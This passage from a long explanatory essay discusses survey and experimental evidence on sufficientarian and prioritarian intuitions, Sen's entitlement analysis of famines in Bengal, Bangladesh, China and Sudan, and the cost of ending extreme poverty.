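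Inoue and colleagues then fitted statistical models to the answers and compared them by the Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower, and so better, when a model fits the data more closely or uses fewer variables. In their prioritarian model, people's preferences depend mainly on how well off the poorer person is in the unequal society and how well off both are in the equal one. In their sufficientarian model, preferences depend on whether the two unequal incomes fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The prioritarian model scored 9,595.4 and the sufficientarian one 9,598.4.

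A difference of three points is small, and each model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the answers. Whether a respondent was a woman had a bigger effect than either threshold. The prioritarian model is also an odd version of prioritarianism, because it records only whether an income is below both thresholds, between them or above both. It therefore relies on thresholds, which prioritarians reject, and ignores differences between people in the same band. Inoue and colleagues present the comparison as a trial of their method and claim only that the sufficientarian model fits no better.

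### Paying to meet other people's needs

The Japanese and American respondents gave up nothing by favouring the poor. In *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026) ran five experiments, most with money at stake, with 446 people in Germany and Georgia. They used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money and the others must accept the result.

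Each participant chose among three ways of dividing income among five people, always with the participant as the second richest. Beforehand, participants read a short text that gave their country's median income and the monthly amount a person needs for basic necessities (630 euros in the German version). One of the choices was the following, with the participant's income listed second.

| Option | Incomes | Total | Number below 630 | Total shortfall |
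|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,910, 1,620, 1,240, 430, 280 | 6,480 | 2 | 550 |
| B | 2,510, 1,720, 1,640, 530, 180 | 6,580 | 2 | 550 |
| C | 2,910, 1,620, 1,040, 730, 180 | 6,480 | 1 | 450 |

The poorest person gets more under option A than under the other options, so economists call A the maximin choice. Option B gives the participant the most, has the highest total and has the smallest gaps between the participant and the others. Of the motives that the researchers considered, only concern for basic needs favours C. They did not consider prioritarianism, but a prioritarian who added up the square roots of these incomes would choose B.

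The other four choices set basic needs against different considerations in the same way. In the choice above, 19 per cent of all participants chose C and 39 per cent chose A. When basic needs were set against self-interest, 28 per cent chose the basic-needs option and 31 per cent the selfish one. Gaps seemed to matter less, as only about 13 per cent chose an option whose only appeal was that it narrowed the gap between the participant and poorer people, and about as many chose one that only narrowed the gap between the participant and the richest person.

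Dohmen and colleagues also emphasise how many people chose the basic-needs option at least once in the five choices, a share they give as 34 per cent in their summary and 48.6 per cent in their results. Neither figure is good evidence that people are guided by a threshold, because someone choosing at random would pick that option at least once 87 per cent of the time. Repeated choices are more informative. About 9 per cent of people chose the option at least four times and 4 per cent chose it every time, compared with 4.5 and 0.4 per cent under random choice. So a small minority does seem to be guided by a threshold, even though every other motive Dohmen and colleagues considered favoured a different option.

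The most realistic of the experiments took place in Tbilisi, where 113 residents divided actual monthly incomes. If a participant chose an option that gave someone 641 lari, and that person already had 600, the experimenters paid the other 41. Some recipients were living below the subsistence level. Only 2.7 per cent of participants chose the basic-needs option at least four times, no more than chance would produce. In a statistical model of all their choices, participants on average gave some weight to basic needs, but the evidence that some people consistently follow a threshold comes from the other experiments.

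The researchers also tested whether people care more about the headcount or the total shortfall. Option C does better than A and B on both, so choosing it doesn't show which one people care about. So they gave about 200 Georgians five further choices in which every option left the same number of people below the line. In all five, a larger share chose the option with the smallest shortfall than in the corresponding original choice, although people who cared only about the headcount would have had less reason to choose it. The share rose from 20 to 32 per cent in the first comparison, and the increase was significant at the 5 per cent level in three of the five.

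Dohmen and colleagues conclude that participants tended to reduce the total shortfall rather than the headcount. The test shows only that people care about the shortfall when the headcount is fixed, because nobody had to accept a higher headcount in return for a smaller shortfall. The poorest person's income was also the same in every option, so people who would otherwise have raised the lowest income no longer had a way to do so. Some of them may have switched to the option that met more needs.

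### Who deserves the money

Philosophers can stipulate that nobody in their examples deserves more than anyone else, but it is harder to get survey respondents to set desert aside, especially when the question concerns wages. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, asked people in a representative Swiss survey to divide 18,000 francs among three new full-time hospital employees: a cleaner, a nurse and a doctor. The employees' descriptions varied in job commitment, health, family situation, gender and ethnic background.

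On average, respondents gave the doctor about 3,150 francs a month more than the cleaner, and the nurse about 800 more. Very committed employees received about 825 francs more than uncommitted ones. Employees with two children got about 300 more than those with none, but poor health made no difference, perhaps because respondents expected the health system or social insurance to deal with it. These figures imply salaries of roughly 4,700 francs for the cleaner, 5,500 for the nurse and 7,800 for the doctor if the three were otherwise alike. Respondents rejected equal pay, but they gave the doctor less than twice as much as the cleaner.

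Respondents who thought actual pay differences in Switzerland were much too large divided the money more equally, while those with high incomes divided it less equally. For every extra 1,000 francs in a respondent's own monthly income, the gap between the doctor's and the cleaner's shares grew by about 110 francs. Respondents could have been favouring people like themselves, though Gilgen and Zangger found little sign of this when they looked at social class.

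The survey shows that merit can count for more than need when the question is about pay. But need here differs from what a sufficientarian means by it. Respondents compensated employees for the cost of children without being told how much a hospital worker needs to live on, so the survey doesn't test whether people believe in a threshold.

### Why the answers differ

In each of these studies, some people gave weight to need, and people did not all follow the same principle. The results differ most on whether people want to make the lowest income as high as possible. The students in North America overwhelmingly preferred another principle, but in the dictator game, when the highest minimum competed with basic needs, about twice as many people chose the highest minimum.

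The cost of helping the poorest probably explains much of this. In the students' practice problem, moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest class by $1,000 and costs the highest class $10,000. In the dictator game, choosing A over B raises the lowest income by 100 and costs the participant 100 and the group as a whole 100. Many people will help the poorest in the second case but not the first, as a prioritarian would expect.

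Telling people how much a person needs also changes the results. The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel, whose design Dohmen and colleagues adapted, gave no such figure, and on average between 48 and 73 per cent of their participants chose the maximin option, the one that was best for the poorest. Dohmen and colleagues suggest that some of these people were worried about unmet needs and chose that option because it seemed most likely to meet them. Stating a figure may also lead people to think of a threshold when they otherwise would not have. Most of those who picked the $1,450 wage in Allard and Cova's studies had just read that $1,400 was the amount required.

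Real money made students in Cologne more selfish. Choosing between basic needs and self-interest, 37 per cent of those who played for money took the selfish option, compared with 21 per cent of those who chose hypothetically. The share choosing basic needs hardly changed, at 20 and 17 per cent. In Tbilisi, though, residents who divided real monthly incomes were about as selfish as those who only imagined doing so (37 and 36 per cent). Laboratory experiments cannot offer people a choice of life prospects, and the sums in the earlier group experiments with students were much smaller than the lifetime incomes Rawls had in mind. Frohlich and Oppenheimer made the stakes feel higher for some groups by giving them a $40 credit and having them choose how to distribute losses from it.

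The samples also limit what we can conclude. Students in Tbilisi chose the basic-needs option much more often than students in Cologne, 33 per cent against 11 per cent when the rival was maximin, but the Tbilisi sample had only 45 students, who were playing for larger sums relative to local incomes. Allard and Cova excluded between 36 and 46 per cent of the people they recruited, so their results describe careful readers. They also suspect that Europeans, who are used to stronger welfare states, might care more about needs than Americans do.

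### What opinion can show about a moral principle

Frohlich and Oppenheimer make the strongest claim for experiments, that they can tell us what is fair. They argue that philosophers have made little progress on justice because each reasons alone, from a particular background, about what impartial people would agree to. In an experiment, they say, we can put a variety of people in conditions that make them impartial and observe what they agree to.

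Their results count against anyone who defends a principle by predicting that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose it. To conclude that the chosen principle is just, we would also need to know that the conditions made people impartial and that they agreed for good reasons. A student who wants insurance against a bad draw isn't judging what is fair to others. Rawls could also reply that his argument concerns people choosing rationally for their whole lives, so what students choose in half an hour for a few dollars doesn't bear on it.

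Allard and Cova don't think popular intuitions settle which theory is right, but they think that if a theory conflicts with what most people believe, its defenders should explain why people are mistaken. Their results put both sides in this position to some extent. Frankfurt said that most of us are unmoved by gaps among people who are well provided for, but a large minority of Allard and Cova's respondents apparently were moved by them. Egalitarians have to explain why the majority left those gaps in place.

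Inoue and colleagues see surveys as part of reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls made famous. We collect our considered judgments about cases, look for principles that account for them, and revise both until they fit together. They worry that philosophers treat their own reactions as everyone's, which makes it too easy to find support for a favourite theory. A survey can correct this. They also suggest that we might give up judgments that don't fit the model with the better score, such as tolerance of inequality among the rich. That seems too quick, because the score measures how well a model predicts people's answers, and a model could score well by predicting their prejudices.

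In the Swiss results, respondents gave women about 225 francs a month less than men, and gave men with Serbo-Croatian or Arabic names about 170 to 180 francs less than men with Swiss names. We don't count this as evidence that women deserve less, because we can identify the bias and know that it has nothing to do with justice. We should be equally willing to ask whether bias explains the judgments we like, including rich respondents' preference for larger rewards at the top and poorer respondents' preference for smaller ones.

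Opinion matters more directly when a moral argument depends on how people will react. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a society that guarantees a minimum can maximise total utility without much further redistribution, since people who have the minimum will accept the system and people without it may rebel. This is partly a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Many of Allard and Cova's respondents objected to large gaps even where everyone's needs were met, but objecting in a survey is much milder than rebelling, and they were judging someone else's country.

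Timmer proposes letting a democratic procedure decide how much is enough. The American group experiment suggests that the result would depend on who takes part and on the voting rule. When mixed groups decided by majority rule, those with more women than men set the floor about $3,600 higher, though with only 31 groups the estimate is very uncertain. When groups had to be unanimous, the balance of men and women made almost no difference, but those with a liberal majority set the floor about $8,300 higher.

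None of these studies tests the egalitarian claim that levelling down is good in one respect. In almost every choice, the option that reduced inequality also helped someone who was worse off. Researchers could ask people about Parfit's natural disaster, but they would have to ask whether the outcome was better in any respect and make sure that respondents weren't answering whether it was better overall.

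## Famines: too little food or too little access to it

Utilitarians, egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians all condemn famines, so famines can't help us choose between their views. But studying a famine can show whether people went hungry because there was too little food or because they couldn't get the food there was. Famines used to be explained, usually, by a drought, flood or war that had cut the food supply. In the 1970s Amartya Sen began to question this explanation by asking how people come to have food.

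### What a person can command

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, points out that starvation means some people don't have enough to eat, which can happen even when their country has plenty of food. In a market economy, people can grow food on land they own or rent, or buy it with wages or with money from selling things they own or have made. They may also be entitled to a pension or another state benefit, or receive gifts and inheritances from relatives.

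Sen uses the term "endowment" for what a person starts with, such as land, tools, savings and the ability to work. The person's exchange entitlement is the set of all bundles of goods they could get with that endowment at current prices and under current laws. If none of those bundles contains enough food, the person will starve unless somebody offers charity. This can happen because the endowment shrinks, as when a family has to sell its field, or because the same endowment buys less, as when a barber's customers stop paying for haircuts.

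Suppose a village has ten farm labourers and ten workers at a new arms factory. Each person needs 400 grams of rice a day, and traders bring in 10 kilos a day, 2 kilos more than the village needs. At first everyone spends half a rupee a day on rice. Then the factory triples its pay, and its workers spend three times as much on rice. Farm wages and the labourers' spending on rice rise by a fifth.

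| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each labourer spends on rice (rupees) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Each factory worker spends on rice (rupees) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Total spent (rupees) | 10 | 21 |
| Price of a kilo (rupees) | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Rice for each labourer (grams) | 500 | 286 |
| Rice for each factory worker (grams) | 500 | 714 |

The village has as much rice as before and the labourers earn more, but they can no longer buy enough to live on. A share-cropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps part of the harvest, would be safer here than a labourer. In ordinary years the labourer's fixed wage is more secure, because a poor harvest doesn't reduce it, but it offers little protection when the price of food doubles.

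Sen uses "entitlement" for what the law allows people to have, whereas Nozick used it for what people have a moral right to. In Sen's sense, a starving person may have no entitlement to the rice in a shop, whatever the morality of the case. Sen notes that people in Bengal died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected, and nobody had broken the law to deprive them of food.

Sen's approach deliberately leaves out looting, people who could get food but don't eat it, and the epidemics that cause many of the deaths in a famine.

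### Bengal, 1943

The official inquiry into the Bengal famine estimated that about 1.5 million people had died, but Sen calculates that the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million. The inquiry mainly blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone and a fungus had damaged the winter crop of 1942, and the Japanese occupation of Burma had cut off imports.

Sen tested this explanation by adding up the rice available each year. For 1943 he counted the crop harvested the previous winter, the spring and autumn crops, and net imports. The total was about 5 per cent below the average for the previous five years but 13 per cent above 1941, when there was no famine. After he included wheat and allowed for population growth, supply per person was still about 9 per cent higher than in 1941.

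The amount farm labourers could buy had changed far more. Sen found wage and price records for the Bolpur area of western Bengal, where people measured rice in seers, a unit of about two pounds.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | Rice that a day's wage would buy (seers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| December 1942 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
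| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.1 |

By May 1943 the wage had risen by about a third and the price of rice more than fivefold. A day's work now bought little more than a pound of rice to feed a whole family.

Sen traces the price rise first to the war. The government paid for military construction largely by printing money, and people with war jobs could spend more on food. Employers and the government supplied cheap food to more than a million workers in Calcutta. Rice prices rose during 1942 even though supply was exceptionally high, which is good evidence that demand started the rise. After the poor winter harvest, farmers and traders held back rice, expecting to sell it for more later, and other provinces refused to let grain leave.

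People who had to buy their rice suffered most. Between January 1943 and May 1944, nearly 10 per cent of fishing families and nearly 5 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3 per cent of peasants and share-croppers. Fishermen also suffered because the authorities had removed larger boats from much of the province to keep them from the Japanese.

### How large was the shortage?

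The economist Peter Bowbrick has been Sen's most persistent critic. Bowbrick (1986), in *The causes of famine*, tried to refute Sen's theory, and Sen replied twice in the same journal. According to *Amartya Sen, the Bengal Famine and the Nobel Prize*, an essay on Bowbrick's website, several economists have used Sen's data to show that food availability in 1943 was the lowest in at least 15 years, and probably 11 per cent below 1941. The essay adds that only emergency action by the government prevented widespread starvation in 1941. If so, 1941 is a poor standard for judging whether there was enough food in 1943. All these estimates rely on very poor crop forecasts, so none is reliable.

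Bowbrick also argues, in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, that no group could have eaten so much extra food that millions of others starved. This argument does not depend on crop figures. To apply it to the village, we can suppose that the factory workers will eat at most 550 grams a day, however rich they become, and that nobody stores rice. The next table shows how much each labourer can buy.

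| Rice reaching the village | Before the pay rises | After the pay rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilos a day | 500 grams | 450 grams |
| 8 kilos a day | 400 grams | 250 grams |

If 10 kilos arrive, the labourers have enough even after the pay rises, because nobody else wants the rest and the price falls until they can afford it. Bowbrick is right about this case. If only 8 kilos arrive, the labourers have just enough before the pay rises but go hungry afterwards. Neither the smaller supply nor the higher pay alone would have caused hunger. Because 8 kilos is exactly what twenty people need, the village has a misallocation rather than a shortage, even though its supply has fallen by a fifth. Evidence that supply fell therefore does not show that it fell below what people needed.

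Bengal had very little food to spare, however. In *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) calculates that a normal rice harvest of 9 million tons provided about a pound a day, or less than 2,000 calories, for each adult man or equivalent. He concludes that there was a real shortfall in 1943, though nobody can measure it accurately.

His best evidence is the government's search for hoarded rice. If traders and farmers had been hoarding large amounts, the food drives of June and August 1943 should have found them. Officials in the districts found a little over 300,000 tons, about twelve days' supply for the province, and judged that almost none of it was surplus. The August search of Calcutta found practically no illegal hoards. In July the authorities prosecuted 622 people for hoarding or profiteering, but only 43 of the cases involved rice.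 People may have hidden some of their stocks, as the minister in charge claimed. But Ó Gráda points out that prices would have fallen further in early 1944 if hoarders had had large stocks to sell.

Ó Gráda blames the famine mainly on the British authorities' refusal to divert food and ships from the war. But his comparison of 24 districts gives Sen some support. Deaths didn't rise more in districts where the harvest fell more. The east suffered most, though the harvest had fallen further in the west. The east normally depended on rice from elsewhere, which didn't arrive in 1943.

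The dispute also depends on which population we consider. A leading rice merchant estimated Bengal's shortfall at a million tons, which would have been less than 2 per cent of India's cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons. A shortage in Bengal could therefore have been a misallocation within India, or within the British Empire. India wasn't rich in grain either, and its government was asking London for wheat, but the loss would have been much easier to bear if spread over the whole country.

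### Bangladesh, 1974

Sen's evidence is stronger for the famine that struck Bangladesh, which had been part of Bengal, thirty years later.

| Year | Rice output (million tons) | Grain available per person (ounces a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| 1972 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| 1973 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| 1974 | 11.8 | 15.9 |
| 1975 | 11.5 | 14.9 |

The famine came in the year with the most food. In the three worst-hit districts, Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, grain per person had risen since 1973 by 11, 10 and 3 per cent. But between June and October the amount of rice that a day's wage would buy fell by about 70 per cent in Mymensingh and 58 per cent in the other two. Floods had also destroyed much of the summer's farm work, so many labourers had no wage. In the surveyed villages, 88 in every 1,000 people in labourers' families died during the famine months, compared with 38 in farmers'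 families.

The pattern is less clear across all 19 districts, where falls in what wages could buy correlated only weakly with the famine's severity (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). Sen calls this significant, but with so few districts it could easily be due to chance. His stronger result is that districts with less grain per person tended to suffer less from the famine (a rank correlation of −0.73), though government deliveries to the worst-hit districts may explain part of this.

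Sen's supply figures also depend on how he dates the harvests. The floods damaged the winter crop, which farmers would not harvest until November, when the famine was already easing. Sen leaves this crop out of the 1974 total because nobody could have eaten it during the famine. If we count it instead of the previous winter's crop, 1974 becomes a poor year. Traders who expected a bad harvest had a reason to hold back rice, so the damage may have raised prices months before the harvest. It can't explain the whole price rise, because the price of rice had risen by 19 per cent in March and 17 per cent in April, before the floods.

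### China, 1959–61

The Chinese famine killed far more people than either of these, and the state rather than the market controlled the grain. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in rural areas. They find that rural people kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine if they had shared it evenly. They also find that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years.

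They attribute this surprising pattern to how the government collected grain. The government took a larger share from more productive regions and couldn't adjust the amounts when the harvest was smaller than planned. Suppose a person needs 50 units of grain a year and the harvest is a fifth smaller than officials expected.

| Grain per person | Less productive region | More productive region |
|---|---|---|
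| Expected harvest | 100 | 160 |
| Amount the state will take | 20 | 80 |
| Actual harvest | 80 | 128 |
| Left to eat | 60 | 48 |

The more productive region grows much more food but ends up without enough. If the two regions have equal populations, people keep 54 units on average, which would be enough for everyone if shared equally. If the state had taken the same percentages of the actual harvest, 20 and 50 per cent, both regions would have kept 64.

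China's harvest did fall, but low local harvests can't explain why more people died in regions where farmers had grown more. The famine also shows that abolishing markets doesn't prevent misallocation. People had less than they needed because of a rule about who could keep grain, and the rule did not depend on prices or wages.

### Hunger today

The world as a whole now has enough food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the supply at close to 3,000 calories per person per day, while the average person needs less than 2,400. The supply includes food that households throw away, but the margin is still large.

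Yet some 645 million people, 7.8 per cent of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, an annual report by five UN agencies. The share was 8.1 per cent in 2024 and 8.6 per cent in 2022. About 309 million of the hungry live in Africa, which for the first time has more hungry people than any other region (UN News, 2026). If each hungry person lacked 300 calories a day, the missing food would amount to less than 1 per cent of the world's supply.

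This comparison can mislead us. The agencies estimate the number of hungry people from each country's food supply, how people there share it and how much they need, so the hunger figure isn't independent evidence about supply. A world total also doesn't show whether a particular country has enough food, or whether its people can pay for imports. Chronic hunger is also different from famine. Sen distinguishes a low level of food consumption, a slow decline in it and a sudden collapse, and a country can make progress against low consumption while still being exposed to a sudden collapse.

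Famines have returned in the last few years. In August 2024 a committee of experts concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region, caused mainly by fighting and the lack of access for aid workers. The committee works under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system UN agencies and aid organisations use to grade hunger. The IPC generally classifies an area as in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about a third of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. None of these criteria concerns how much food the country has.

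The World Food Programme and two other agencies reported in *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) that nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in five of the population, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse in May 2026. They gave conflict, displacement and restricted aid as causes. By October a drought had hit roughly half the country, reducing the supply of food and raising its price, according to a statement carried by allAfrica (2026). The IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in parts of Darfur and the neighbouring Kordofan region. The failures of supply and access now make each other worse, because a family that has lost its crop to drought needs the markets and aid that the war has disrupted.

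Sudan also shows a limit that Sen acknowledged in his approach. The approach explains how people can starve while everyone obeys the law, but it explains much less about hunger where armed men take food or stop it from arriving.

### From causes to obligations

We cannot rerun a famine with one cause removed to see what would have happened. In the village, the labourers would have had enough if the food supply had not fallen or if factory pay had not risen, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Comparing groups or regions within the same famine helps more. But labourers starving before landowners doesn't show whether food was short, because a shortage would also have raised prices and hurt labourers first. Higher mortality in regions with more food, as in China, is much better evidence of misallocation.

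The entitlement approach is very hard to refute with a case history. A farmer whose crop fails and who can't afford to buy food has lost an entitlement, so the approach fits famines with a food shortage as well as famines without one. A case history can refute the more specific claim that a particular famine happened without a large fall in food supply. Critics who reject that claim about Bengal can still accept most of what Sen writes about who starved and why.

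Politics also affects whether a loss of food becomes a famine. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because newspapers report hunger and voters can punish a government that ignores it. Ó Gráda points out that Bengal had an elected ministry but also wartime censorship. News of the October cyclone took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister, and the public didn't learn the real scale of the damage until January.

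If there was enough food, somebody could have prevented the deaths, but not everyone who held food necessarily had a duty to give it up. In China the responsibility is fairly clear, since the state that took the grain could have returned it. In Bengal, traders could have sold their rice for less, the other provinces could have lifted their export bans, and the British government could have sent ships. Thomas Pogge would ask which of them had helped to cause the hunger, while Peter Singer would ask only who could relieve it without unreasonable sacrifice. Nozick would usually protect the traders' ownership of their rice, but not if they had taken control of everything people needed to live.

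What a government must give up to help also matters. In September 1943 the minister responsible for shipping told Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, that he had too few ships for the military operations the cabinet had approved. Someone who accepts that this was a serious reason not to help could still think that the government, which ruled India and had taken away Bengal's boats, owed more to Bengal than a neutral country would have. The viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, had told Bengal's premier in January 1943 that he must find rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short".

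Officials can also use the claim that there is enough food as an excuse for doing nothing. When the war cabinet discussed Bengal on 31 July 1943, it put India's lack of grain down to hoarding rather than any "physical deficiency", and concluded that imports wouldn't solve the problem. It offered a token 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. Sen also thought there had been no exceptional shortage, but he argued that stopping a famine takes a large public supply of food, whatever the cause, because the government needs food to distribute and traders who see it arrive have less reason to hold back their own.

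## Poverty statistics: growth, redistribution and where the line is drawn

Poverty statistics cover more than a lack of food by measuring what people consume or earn in a day. Economists draw a poverty line, count the people below it and add up how far they fall short. They can then compare the total shortfall with what everyone else has.

The best-known poverty line is the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3 a day in international dollars at 2021 prices. As Our World in Data explains, one of these dollars buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The Bank sets the line at the median of the poverty lines that low-income countries use, rather than by working out what a person needs. The result is much less than a healthy diet costs. In the Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, three of its economists defend such a low line, arguing that it directs scarce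 resources to the people in greatest need.

### The cost of closing the gap

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live below the poverty line. The World Bank blog post *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts their average consumption at $1.95 a day, compared with a world average of $22.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
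|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall per day | 811 million × $1.05 | $852 million |
| Total shortfall per year | $852 million × 365 | $311 billion |
| Share of world consumption | 9.8% of people × $1.05 ÷ $22 | about 0.5% |

If we could give each poor person exactly what they lack, ending extreme poverty would take about 0.5% of world consumption. An equal split of that consumption would give everyone $22 a day, so poverty at this line results from misallocation rather than a shortage.

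The figures are imprecise. In June 2025 the World Bank adopted new price data, new surveys and a new poverty line, which raised its count of poor people in 2022 from 713 to 838 million although nobody had become poorer. In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) cut its estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million, more than the fall of roughly 13 million it expects between 2024 and 2026. Even if the true shortfall were twice the estimate, it would be only 1 per cent of world consumption.

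A larger problem is that nobody knows what most poor households consume. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, point out that the surveys typically reach no more than one person in 10,000. If payments depended on reported consumption, people would have a reason to report less. Governments therefore usually estimate consumption from things they can see, such as what a house is made of.

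Suppose ten people live in houses that look alike. Three of them have $1, $2 and $2.50 a day, and the other seven have more than $3. The three need a total of $3.50 more a day to reach $3 each. A government that can't tell the ten apart has to give each of them $2 a day to be sure that everyone reaches $3, which costs $20 a day, almost six times as much.

The real ratio seems to be similar. Sahoo and colleagues used surveys from 23 countries with half of the world's poor, and estimate that well-designed payments would cost 5.5 times the amount by which they reduced the shortfall and would still leave 1 per cent of people below the line. The Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the cost of doing this worldwide at about $318 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of world output. An earlier draft used the Bank's previous line of $2.15 at 2017 prices and found that reaching the $3 line would cost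 1.5 times as much, so the worldwide cost may be nearer $480 billion.

That is much less than 5.5 times $311 billion, largely because one sum is in US dollars and the other is in international dollars. A US dollar exchanged for rupees buys far more in India than it would in the United States, so raising someone's consumption there by one international dollar costs a donor much less than one US dollar. The estimate excludes the cost of running the programme.

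Judging policies by headcount can favour people just below the line over the poorest. But Sahoo and colleagues found that payments designed to reduce the total shortfall cut the headcount at no greater cost than payments designed to cut the headcount itself. They think this is partly because the best payments for reducing the headcount are harder to compute. Still, the result suggests that a government wouldn't have to neglect the poorest to reduce the headcount.

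### Madagascar, India and the world

The shortfall is small compared with the world's consumption but large compared with what the poorest countries have. Fabre (2024), in *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030*, asks which countries could close the gap by themselves. Fabre assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2030, then calculates what tax on consumption above $6.85 a day would bring everyone up to the old $2.15 poverty line.

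| Place | Average consumption per day in 2030 | Share of people below $2.15 | Tax needed on consumption above $6.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | $2.00 | 72% | 621% |
| Burundi | $2.50 | 60% | 286% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | $3.20 | 45% | 103% |
| Nigeria | $4.50 | 20% | 20% |
| India | $7.10 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Whole world | $23.60 | 5% | 0.2% |

A rate above 100 per cent means that a government could take everything people had above $6.85 and still not raise enough. Malawi and South Sudan are in this position too. India, a middle-income country, could close its gap with a tax of half a per cent.

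Only Madagascar has a shortage in the strict sense, because its average is below the line. In Congo an equal split would give everyone $3.20 a day, but to bring everyone up to $2.15 the government would have to take whatever anyone had above $6.70, and people on $6.70 are poor by most standards. A country can have enough on average to bring everyone up to the line even though its better-off residents have little to spare.

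Fabre's calculation assumes that nobody works less because of the tax and that governments find every poor person at no cost. If governments had to spend 5.5 times the shortfall, as Sahoo and colleagues' estimate suggests, India's tax would rise to about 3 per cent, which it could manage, but Nigeria's would rise to more than 100 per cent. Nigeria may therefore be unable to end extreme poverty alone, even though it has no shortage.

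The task is comparatively easy for the world as a whole. Fabre calculates that a tax of 1.2 per cent on consumption above $100 a day would be enough, and that only 0.14 per cent of world income would have to move between countries. Whether people in Madagascar are poor because there is too little income or because income is badly divided therefore depends on whether we count only Madagascar's income or the whole world's.

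### Whose surplus counts

Thomas Nagel defended the country as the unit in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), arguing that demands for equality arise only within a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws permit. Nobody has that kind of authority over Malagasy and Swiss people together, so the gap between them is not unjust in the same way.

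Nagel held that we owe basic help to people in desperate need whatever our political relation to them, so he did not think the Swiss may ignore Madagascar. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls similarly argued that well-off societies must help those too burdened to set up decent institutions, but only until they have them. He did not extend the difference principle to relations between countries. Both are in effect egalitarians about justice within a country and closer to sufficientarians about what we owe people abroad.

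Thomas Pogge blames the world economic order for severe poverty, and he objects in particular to the rules that let whoever controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. A general who seizes power can sell the country's copper, keep the money and leave the debt to the next government. These rules make coups more attractive, and the people who suffer from the coups never agreed to the rules. Since the same rules affect people's shares in every country, Pogge thinks people everywhere can demand a justification for them.

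Rawls put more weight on domestic causes. Bucelli quotes his view that great evils such as poverty "follow from political injustice" and will disappear once societies have decent institutions. Rawls noted that Japan had prospered with few natural resources while Argentina, with many, had struggled. Pogge replies by comparing countries to pupils in a class. If some pupils learn more than others, the differences must come partly from the pupils, but the whole class may still be learning too little because of the teacher. The comparison shows that global causes can exist alongside domestic ones, but not how much poverty global rules cause.

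Nagel ties the demand for justification to laws that a state makes in its subjects' name, so a conqueror who claimed to act only for himself would seem to owe his subjects less justification than an elected government does. Nagel could say that the conqueror wrongs them in a worse way, but that doesn't explain why they should have a weaker complaint about their shares.

The two sides recommend much the same thing on extreme poverty, since a transfer of 0.14 per cent of world income falls well within Nagel's duty to help people in desperate need. They differ about what rich countries would owe once everyone in Madagascar had reached the poverty line, when the average person there would still have only a small fraction of what the average Swiss person has.

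### Growth or a change in shares

From 1990 to 2026 the number of people below $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion to 811 million. The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes most of the fall to broad-based growth in East and South Asia. Economists can check such claims by splitting a fall in poverty into a part due to growth and a part due to changes in people's shares. The next table describes a country of five people with a poverty line of $3.

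| Situation | Daily incomes in dollars | Average | Number below $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1, 2, 2.50, 4.50, 10 | 4 | 3 |
| With the growth but the old shares | 1.25, 2.50, 3.13, 5.63, 12.50 | 5 | 2 |
| With the new shares but no growth | 1.60, 2.80, 3.20, 4.40, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Last year | 2, 3.50, 4, 5.50, 10 | 5 | 1 |

Here growth alone would have lifted one person over the line and the change in shares would have lifted another, so each accounts for half of the fall. The economist Aart Kraay applied this method to developing countries in "When Is Growth Pro-Poor?" (2006) and found that over longer periods growth in average incomes explained most of the differences in how poverty changed.

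According to World Bank figures, consumption in sub-Saharan Africa grew faster in percentage terms for poorer households than for richer ones between 2000 and 2019, but growth there was modest. In East Asia, consumption grew by more than 6 per cent a year for most of the population. A person living on $1.95 a day needs about 43 years to reach $3 at 1 per cent annual growth, but less than eight years at 6 per cent.

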